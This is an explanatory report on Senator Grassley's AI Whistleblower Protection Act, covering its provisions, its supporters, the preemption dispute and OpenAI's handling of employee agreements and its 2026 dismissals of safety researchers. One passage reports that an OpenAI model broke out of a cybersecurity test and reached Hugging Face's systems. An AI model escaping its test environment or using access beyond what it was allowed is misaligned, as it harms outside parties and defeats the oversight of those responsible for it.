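# How Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower efforts were received

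## Grassley's questions to OpenAI and the bill he introduced

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 as its lead sponsor. The bill would forbid employers to punish people who report certain dangers, security lapses or lawbreaking related to artificial intelligence. It came a year after a dispute over contracts that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked departing employees to sign. As of early December 2026, there is no known vote on the bill in either chamber of Congress.

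Lee (2025), in *National Whistleblower Day Urges Protections for Federal and AI Whistleblowers*, traces Grassley's advocacy for whistleblowers to the 1980s, when he co-wrote amendments to the False Claims Act that give people who report fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. The AI bill includes no such reward and deals only with employers' retaliation against workers who speak out.

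### From the exit agreements to the letter to Altman

In May 2024 press reports revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign broad exit agreements. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the company shares or share-like pay that they had already earned. The agreements included a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticize the company even on the basis of public facts. (A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a different promise: to keep the company's confidential information secret.)

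Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million by refusing and that the clause would have bound him for life. He later joined 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing the June 2024 Right to Warn letter, which asked that AI workers be free to voice their concerns.

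OpenAI backed down after the story came out. The Washington Post reported in August 2024 that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with provisions that let it cancel vested equity, a power he said it had never used. The change dealt with criticism of the company. Whistleblowers went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, with the separate question of whether OpenAI's other paperwork discouraged people from going to the government.

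The SEC has rules against nondisclosure agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, so the complaint to the agency did not depend on any law about AI. According to The Washington Post, the complaint alleged that OpenAI had illegally issued restrictive severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements that could penalize workers for approaching federal regulators. A letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers was sent to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, dated July 1, 2024. It referred to the complaint and urged the agency to enforce its rules swiftly and aggressively.

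The affair reached the public through Grassley, whose office shared the whistleblowers' letter with reporters. His office told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had provided its copy. Grassley said in a statement that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a chilling effect on people's right to speak up, and that its nondisclosure agreements "must change."

His staff then contacted OpenAI twice in July to ask for its past and current employment agreements. A spokesperson for the senator told The Washington Post that the staff had received nothing by the end of the month. On August 1 Grassley wrote directly to Altman, with a deadline of August 15. He asked what OpenAI had changed in its employee agreements so that people could take concerns to federal regulators without penalty, and requested supporting documents. He also asked how many times employees had sought to raise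 concerns with federal authorities, and whether the SEC was investigating the company.

In the letter, Grassley tied these contract questions to safety. He cited an earlier Post report that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4 Omni into a week to meet a May release date, and argued that the episode showed the harm restrictive NDAs could do. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said its whistleblower policy already protected reports to any government agency. Days earlier, four Democratic senators and an independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, had also written to Altman, asking how OpenAI would keep its public safety commitments. Schatz later sponsored Grassley's bill.

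### What the bill protects

Existing federal law gave many AI workers little protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees of publicly traded companies, but only if their disclosure involves securities or shareholder fraud or a violation of SEC rules. A researcher at a private company who thought a model was dangerous, but could not name a law that releasing it would break, had a weak claim. Grassley's bill addresses this gap through its definitions.

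The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025; S.1792) protects reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability." An AI violation can be any violation of federal law, including regulations, that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI or occurs during it. Even where nobody has broken a law, it can also be a failure to "appropriately respond" when AI may present a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. LawAI, a group that analyzes AI law and policy, considers this coverage of lawful conduct the bill's most important feature.

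Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and has about three decades of case law behind it. The words about failing to respond appropriately are new, and critics have objected to them.

The bill defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone, such as a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. The obvious example is the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. To count as "emerging", a system must match or exceed what people generally consider state of the art at the time of the lapse. This part of the bill would probably not cover a poorly guarded copy of a model several generations old.

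In every category, the worker can be mistaken as long as they reasonably believe the conduct fits the definition. The reporting itself must be lawful.

The bill covers present and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as any person in commerce, or in an industry affecting commerce, who pays a covered individual for work. It sets no minimum size or computing power, and it covers the "use" of AI as well as its development, so a hospital or bank that runs an AI system could be an employer under the bill, just as OpenAI could. The sponsors' announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), uses the term "AI employees," which is narrower than the bill's text.

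To whom the worker speaks matters as much as what the worker says. Outside the company, the bill protects reports to:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress

A worker may report misconduct within the company to a supervisor, or to someone else who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop it. The bill also covers testifying or helping in a resulting investigation by an agency or Congress. It does not list journalists or the general public among those to whom a worker may report.

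### How a retaliation claim would run

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that an unreleased, state-of-the-art model is stored on a server that outsiders could access. She reports it to the head of security. A month later the company fires her, citing poor performance.

The bill forbids a company to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a security vulnerability to someone with authority to fix it. The punishments it names include dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, blacklisting and harassment. The ban also covers "post-employment" terms, which would matter to people in Kokotajlo's position, whose dispute with OpenAI concerned what would happen after they left.

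The whistleblower must file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor before she can go to court. The bill uses the complaint procedure in section 42121(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which protects aviation workers who report safety problems. The Labor Department must notify the company and anyone else she names.

The borrowed procedure also sets the burdens of proof. Gitau and colleagues explain that she must show, by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not), that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It need not have been the main or only reason. The burden then shifts to the company to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps in a case like hers, where the employer can point to a performance review and her evidence is mostly the timing of the dismissal.

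If the Labor Department reaches no final decision within 180 days, and the whistleblower did not cause the delay in bad faith, she may sue in federal district court regardless of the amount in dispute. Either side can demand a jury trial. Oddly, the U.S. Senate text applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to the Labor Department complaint but omits them from the paragraph on court actions. A judge would presumably have to decide whether the contributing-factor standard also applies in court.

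The bill lets a worker sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when the worker knew or should have known the material facts, but never more than ten years after the retaliation. It does not say which of the first two periods governs when they differ. Gitau and colleagues read it as whichever ends later, and that must be right, because if the earlier date governed, no claim could be brought after six years and the ten-year cap would have no effect. None of these periods applies to the Labor Department complaint. The bill leaves that first deadline to the aviation statute, so a worker who misses it gets little help from the longer time limits for lawsuits.

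If the engineer wins, whether before the department or in court, the bill makes four kinds of relief mandatory:

- her job back, with the seniority she would have had
- twice the back pay she is owed, with interest
- compensatory damages, including litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees
- any other remedy the Secretary or the court finds appropriate

Had she earned $250,000 a year and spent two years without other income, the doubled back pay would come to $1 million before interest.

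No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive or alter the rights and remedies the bill creates. That expressly includes agreements requiring a worker to go through arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court) or mediation before seeking relief.

The bill does not abolish NDAs. In an interview published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley described himself as a supporter of free enterprise and said the legislation was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements" or ending companies' right to confidentiality. So the engineer's NDA would still bar her from selling the model's design to a competitor. It would lose its force only where the company used it to punish or prevent the kind of report that the bill protects, at least on Gitau and colleagues' reading.

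### Sponsors, committees and the defense bill

Grassley introduced S.1792 on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and three Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Schatz. Two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced the companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House the same day (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

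The Senate sent its version of the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a committee vote on it. The House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce.

Neither bill seems to have moved since. In May 2026, BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, listed Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin as the Senate bill's seventh sponsor, but the last recorded action was still the referral a year earlier. A June 2026 copy of wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page lists the same last action. For the House bill, Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page recorded no votes as of May 2026 and listed six sponsors, only one of them a Republican.

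On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons filed amendment SA 6115 to S.4784, the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes a defense authorization nearly every year, so members often use it to advance measures that are unlikely to get floor time on their own. The amendment looks like an attempt to do this with the stalled whistleblower bill, S.1792, but the evidence is thin, and a close match between the two texts is unconfirmed. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment's two sponsors and the bill it would amend, but not its subject or text. The sponsors' names are not enough to identify the subject, since Coons and Blackburn, who both sponsor the whistleblower bill, filed another amendment together on the same day.

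The entry closes with the words "ordered to lie on the table," which in the Senate means that the amendment is on file and its sponsors may call it up later, not that it was defeated. Senators filed more than 350 amendments to the defense bill that day, and most amendments of this kind never get a vote. On July 13 the Congressional Record (2026) still described other amendments to S.4784 as "intended to be proposed."

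Whistleblower protections could also pass as part of a broader AI bill. Obernolte, the House sponsor, put forward a much broader discussion draft with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section headed "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers," the same heading that Grassley's bill uses. CNBC reported that Lieu has also included whistleblower provisions in his own wide-ranging AI bill.

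No committee or floor vote on S.1792, H.R.3460 or SA 6115 can be found as of early December 2026. Records for the autumn are sparse, and it is unclear what the Senate did with the defense bill's amendments after mid-July. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues still described whistleblower protection as a proposal before Congress. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses, and Grassley or another member would have to reintroduce it.

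## Why whistleblower and AI safety groups back the bill

Six groups endorsed the bill when it was introduced, according to Senator Chris Coons's office. The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition work on whistleblowing and fraud. The Center for AI Policy, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaign on AI.

### The endorsements

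Five of the six groups gave reasons for their support, and not all wanted the same thing from whistleblowers. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy wanted the federal government to have accurate information about AI's dangers to public health and safety. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called the bill a "safety valve" that would get national security concerns to regulators in time to prevent harm. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said employees had firsthand knowledge of dangerous practices and should not have to fear retaliation. Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition mentioned investors as well as safety, and existing securities law already addresses the concern about investors better than it addresses the others.

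The Government Accountability Project appeared on the list without a statement. It later signed two joint letters giving reasons to support the bill, but no separate explanation from the group can be found.

Stephen Kohn, the whistleblower lawyer who co-founded and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, made the largest claims. In a letter to Grassley on the day the bill was introduced, Kohn (2025) wrote that with proper whistleblower protections the government would be able to "police and regulate" AI. That goes too far, because the bill gives no agency new power over AI companies, though it might bring officials more information.

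Kohn made a stronger argument in a statement that Schweller (2025) reported the same day in *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. He objected to companies rushing unsafe technology to market to beat their competitors, and called on Congress to act immediately. His organization had been pointing out for a year that AI workers lack the kind of industry-specific whistleblower laws that protect nuclear and airline safety workers. It also argued on national security grounds that protected workers could report the theft of AI by foreign adversaries, or its use by terrorists, in time for someone to stop it (National Whistleblower Center, *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

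In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate committee in charge of the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office published the letter and its signers' names. All six original endorsers except the Center for AI Policy signed, as did the Secure AI Project and two groups that support whistleblowers, Psst.org and The Signals Network. Other signers included the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA (a labor group) and the Young People's Alliance. A labor or consumer group can support the bill without holding any view on catastrophic AI risk, which helps explain why so many groups signed.

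Some prominent AI safety organizations, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, were not among the 22. Their absence is not evidence that they oppose the bill.

The signers told Cassidy that employees, more than regulators, had been among the first to warn of technology's risks, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal." As evidence, they referred in general terms to engineers, researchers and former staff, and cited only one specific case, the Right to Warn letter.

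### Testing the argument

Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) make the argument more fully. They say that insiders see dangers first, that many AI dangers are not yet illegal, that existing law mostly protects reports of illegality, and that a ban on retaliation places little burden on companies.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that often only the people who helped create a model will know enough to identify its risks. Governments can also learn about risks from safety tests, audits and incident reports, but the United States required very little of this when the paper was written. California, New York and Illinois now have laws that require companies building the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

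Bullock and Arnold expected insiders to remain useful even under such rules. They cited the SEC, which oversees one of the most heavily regulated parts of the economy and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The figures are good evidence that insiders know things regulators don't. They are weaker evidence that protection from retaliation is enough to get insiders to talk, because the SEC also pays for tips, which Grassley's bill does not do.

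Supporters have also cited a disclosure that Grassley's bill would not protect. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a whistleblower coalition's December letter to congressional leaders, cites Meta's internal guidelines, which allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. The public learned of the guidelines because someone gave documents to the media, but the bill covers only reports to the government or within the company.

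**Many AI dangers are not yet illegal.** Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose new model can be manipulated into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misstates its test results in public and releases the model. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but beforehand an employee could not be sure the company had broken any law. The example would be clearer without the false public statements, which are the part most likely to be illegal already.

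They also cite Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took until 2005 to settle the legal questions that it and its successors raised, and by then the technology had changed.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ask what would have happened to an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government. An employee who came forward after the break-in could probably have pointed to a violation of computer crime law, but it is unclear whether current law would have protected one who had only a danger to report.

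The argument that existing law mostly protects reports of illegality was close to right in mid-2025 but now needs qualifying. According to Bullock and Arnold, the most important existing protection for AI workers was California's general whistleblower statute, which covers only violations of law. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that some workers may also be able to use the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial reform law, when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in marketing its AI or courting investors.

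California has since partly closed this gap with SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks even when no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Grassley's "substantial and specific danger" standard would cover much smaller hazards and apply in every state.

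Some private-sector workers already have comparable protection. Bullock and Arnold cite railroad workers, whom the law protects when they report hazardous safety or security conditions.

**A ban on retaliation puts little burden on companies.** Bullock and Arnold observe that the bill would not delay products, prescribe safety practices or require paperwork. Companies would comply by not punishing whistleblowers. They add that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, both wary of AI regulation, reacted favorably to whistleblower bills like SB 53. Casado and Ball's support for the idea does not amount to an endorsement of Grassley's bill.

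The claim holds for regulatory burden, but it leaves out lawsuits. A company that dismisses a poor performer soon after she reports a danger may have to defend the decision before a jury, and could owe double back pay if it loses. Careful employers would face this risk as well as vindictive ones. No one seems to have estimated the cost, though aviation employers already operate under similar rules.

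Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee hand a company's technical secrets to a competitor. They think the bill avoids this by limiting what workers may report and to whom. They concede that these limits mean it probably won't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

The groups also argue that legislation is needed because OpenAI's retreat in 2024 bound only OpenAI. Any other AI company could still offer departing staff the same kind of contract. A court might refuse to enforce it against a real whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could keep people quiet anyway. The bill's ban on waivers would settle in advance whether such a contract could be enforced against whistleblowers.

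In June 2025 Bullock and Arnold judged that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had bipartisan support and no opposition from industry. Eighteen months later, it still has not had a vote.

### The dispute over preemption

The bill's supporters disagree about what should pass alongside it. Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor in the House, has long wanted Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Bullock and Arnold describe him as the driving force behind a preemption provision in the Republicans' 2025 budget bill. The Senate struck that provision 99 to 1.

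When preemption came up again late that year, the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and eight other organizations signed the December letter, along with seven individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo. They strongly supported Grassley's bill but wrote that Congress must "never" trade federal whistleblower protections for preemption.

In the letter that Transparency International U.S. published, the coalition argued that whistleblowers need laws they can cite when they report wrongdoing. If Congress eliminated state AI laws, the coalition said, workers could no longer report violations of them and would lose protections like those in SB 53. It added that Grassley's bill would fall short of its potential without meaningful AI laws.

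The point about state protections is strong, but the one about Grassley's bill is weaker because the only violations the bill covers are of federal law. Without state AI laws, workers could still report the same violations and substantial dangers under the bill. The harm would come mainly from losing the states' own whistleblower protections and regulators able to act on workers' reports.

Six months later, on June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a version of the trade in their draft Great American AI Act, which combined whistleblower protections with a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

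The House draft's whistleblower section copies much of Grassley's bill, including complaints to the Labor Department, double back pay and the ban on waivers. The section has no expiry date, so it would outlast the preemption. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law and drops the category for security vulnerabilities. An engineer who reported a poorly secured model would have no clear claim unless storing it that way violated federal law.

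Bullock calls Grassley's bill the "gold standard" and the draft's whistleblower section a serious defect. He thinks the section adds little, because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report lawbreaking.

However, the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A worker's lawyer could argue that this restores the missing category, but a court might reply that Congress wrote those paragraphs for government staff. The argument would be a poor one for a worker to rely on when deciding whether to speak.

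Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would raise leading state whistleblower protections to nationwide standards, and listed SB 53 among the laws it would "federalize." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. If the draft preempted SB 53's whistleblower protections, a California worker could lose the right to report a catastrophic but lawful risk, and gain a federal right that largely duplicates what state law already provides. General state employment laws and common-law remedies would survive, so this preemption is less sweeping than the kind the December coalition feared.

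Most advocates judged the draft on its preemption of state AI laws and said little about its whistleblower section. Carson called overriding state laws a "generational mistake." The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that Carson's organization also released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states urging Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws.

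A much larger coalition asked Congress to reject the draft outright. Its letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, acknowledges some worthwhile provisions but does not discuss whistleblowers. Several signers of the Cassidy letter also signed this one, including the National Employment Law Project and the Tech Oversight Project, but the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project did not.

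Bullock viewed the draft more favorably than most of these critics. He considered it the best federal framework for advanced AI yet proposed, and thought even a flawed whistleblower section was slightly better than none. But he concluded that the preemption would make the draft as written do more harm than good. He reported that Trahan's office had signaled it might fix the whistleblower section.

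Some groups that had endorsed Grassley's bill did not make whistleblower protection a condition of supporting a federal AI law. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Encode and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders with their minimum demands for such a law: binding safety standards, independent evaluations and room for states to go further. They cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. By contrast, passing the bill is a central policy priority for the National Whistleblower Center, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*.

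The bargain has since lost support in Congress. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their draft (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By early December, Trahan had revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither the new version nor the two other major AI safety proposals before Congress would override stronger state laws. Obernolte was still talking with Trahan but had not formally signed on to the new version.

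## How former lab employees and AI companies responded

Workers at AI companies asked for protection almost a year before Grassley introduced his bill. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

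### What the letter asked for and what the bill offers

The letter addressed companies, not Congress. Its signers wanted four commitments, and Grassley's bill would write only parts of two of them into law:

| What the signers asked companies to do | Would the bill require it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and never hold back vested equity to punish it | Partly | No contract could waive the right to report to the government or within the company, but a ban on public criticism could stand |
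| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization | No | The bill protects people who report but does not make companies set up a channel |
| Support open criticism, and let staff take concerns to the public, the board, regulators or an independent organization, while protecting trade secrets | Partly | The bill protects reports to regulators, but not to the public or to independent organizations |
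| Not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No | The bill does not protect going public, even as a last resort |

The clearest difference concerns going public. The signers wanted to keep the freedom to tell the public until an adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that employees should use such a process first once it was in place, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

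Grassley's bill would not protect an employee who goes public after the government fails to act. Suppose an engineer tells a federal agency that her company is about to release a dangerous model, and the agency does nothing. The bill would forbid the company to punish her for that report. If she then gave the test results to a newspaper, the bill would not stop the company from firing her.

The bill might not protect even a report to the company's board. The Senate text covers internal reports to a supervisor, or to another individual "working for the employer" who seems to have the authority to act. An outside director may not fit that description, though a chief executive who sits on the board does.

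It is unclear whether the bill would have saved Daniel Kokotajlo's equity, which was about 85% of his family's net worth. The bill forbids punishing people for providing information, but OpenAI threatened his shares because he refused to sign a contract. Under the bill, he could have signed and still gone to a regulator, because the contract could not have waived that right. But he wanted to be able to speak publicly. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, quotes him as saying in May 2024 that he wanted "to retain my ability to criticize the company."

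In other ways, the bill offers more than the signers requested. It covers independent contractors and protects reports to Congress. It also lets workers enforce their rights in court, whereas a company could abandon a voluntary commitment when it became inconvenient.

### What the signers have said since

Kokotajlo is the only named signer who clearly supports the bill. He spoke at National Whistleblower Day on Capitol Hill on July 30, 2025, about eleven weeks after Grassley introduced it. Lee's account of the event focuses on Kokotajlo's warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. Kokotajlo said that whoever controlled such systems might end up controlling the world, and that the companies did not know how to control the systems.

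Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* connects Kokotajlo's appearance more directly to the bill. The law firm, which represented anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, captions him as "talking about the need for" the Act, but in the remarks it quotes, he calls for "legislation" without naming a bill. Kokotajlo said that, apart from the money, he and his wife had worried about whether they were legally in the clear. He said it would help to have a law establishing that "if you see something, you are allowed to say something."

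He also wanted a middle ground between staying silent and quitting to go public, where a worker could keep her job and talk quietly to regulators. The bill is much closer to this request than to the 2024 letter. In December 2025, he signed the coalition letter that opposed preemption and strongly supported Grassley's bill by name.

William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher who signed in 2024, testified to the Senate that September, eight months before this bill existed. According to AIWI's summary, he said that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe, and that whistleblower protections were urgently needed.

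It is unclear whether Saunders or the other named signers of the letter back the bill. A signer who wanted the right to go public could find it too weak, and one satisfied with company commitments might not want a federal law. Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and Nanda leads a research team at Google DeepMind.

### OpenAI's answers

In its public reply to the Right to Warn letter, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four commitments. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." She also mentioned an "Integrity Line" that employees could use to raise concerns anonymously at any hour. The hotline partly met the signers' request, but they had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent organization. AIWI reports that Google did not respond to reporters' requests for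 comment.

OpenAI responded through the press to Grassley's August 2024 letter to Sam Altman. Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected reports to government agencies, and that OpenAI had updated its documents after voiding the non-disparagement terms. Altman wrote on X that he wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns.

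This answered only part of the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the complaint also alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up rewards that Congress had created for informants. Dropping a ban on criticism would not remove either requirement. Bourgeois's description of the policy suggests that OpenAI no longer required its consent for reports to the government, but only the agreements could confirm this.

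Grassley had asked OpenAI to provide the documents by August 15, and it is unclear whether the company met that deadline. OpenAI had sent a written reply to Brian Schatz's group of senators the day before Grassley's letter, so it was willing to answer Congress formally about its safety commitments.

Grassley had reason to ask for documents. Altman had apologized in May and said he had not known that the exit agreements let OpenAI take back equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. OpenAI also promised to release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the obligation was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements, and counts five who have publicly said that OpenAI released them, though others may have been released without saying so.

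OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, saying the policy had long been in place, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI's preliminary review found that the protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that it was unclear how independent investigations were from the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. Grassley's bill would make protections legally binding for the reports it covers, but it would leave companies free to decide how to run their internal investigations.

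### Other companies and the bill

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had also been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since June 1, and that it would not enforce the terms people had already signed.

According to AIWI, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, scored companies in January 2026 on disclosing whether their contracts allow safety-related whistleblowing. Only Anthropic received 10 out of 10. OpenAI and Google each received 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received 0. A zero meant that a company had disclosed no such protection, not necessarily that its contracts silenced people. OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published a complete whistleblowing policy, though Anthropic had promised to do so.

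These policies are weak evidence of what the companies think of Grassley's bill. A company with a generous policy might welcome a law that held its competitors to the same standard, or it might prefer to keep a policy it can revise rather than give former employees a right they could enforce before a jury.

It is unclear where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the industry's trade associations stand on the bill. No AI company was among the six groups that endorsed it when it was introduced. It is also unclear whether the federal AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would protect whistleblowers.

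The best evidence of industry's attitude is now old. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold observed a "lack of any substantial pushback from industry to date" but warned that opposition might still emerge in the coming weeks. It is unclear whether any did. Even if companies have stayed quiet, that would not mean they accept the bill, because they have little reason to fight one that no committee has taken up.

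The investor Martin Casado and the commentator Dean Ball reacted favorably to California's SB 53, but their reactions do not show how they view the federal bill. SB 53 deals with the most advanced models, so an investor could consistently support it and oppose the federal bill, which would expose many more of the companies in a typical portfolio to lawsuits.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said it did so after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out. The company did not publicly explain what each researcher had done.

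*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Disappearing messages would make it harder for OpenAI to establish what the three had shared, but they do not show that anyone shared a secret.

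Researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and they denied leaking information to the press about model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

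- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing materials. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Balesni was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations."
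- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's explanation and the researchers' could both be partly true. A company can have a real rule about confidential information and still enforce it unevenly or change how it interprets it. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without knowing what the researchers shared.

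Grassley's bill would probably not have protected the fired employees on the facts known so far, because it would not protect disclosures to METR and Redwood, which are not government agencies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether the firings were justified.

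Korbak might have an argument under the part of the bill on internal reports, which protects information given to an individual "working for the employer" whom the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate misconduct. The Hugging Face break-in may well have violated federal computer crime law, and OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the incident. A lawyer could argue that METR's investigators were, for this purpose, working for OpenAI. A court might well disagree, since METR was valuable as an investigator because it was independent. The argument would be of little help to Balesni, whose contacts concerned industry commitments, and of no help to Wang, whose account involves an email.

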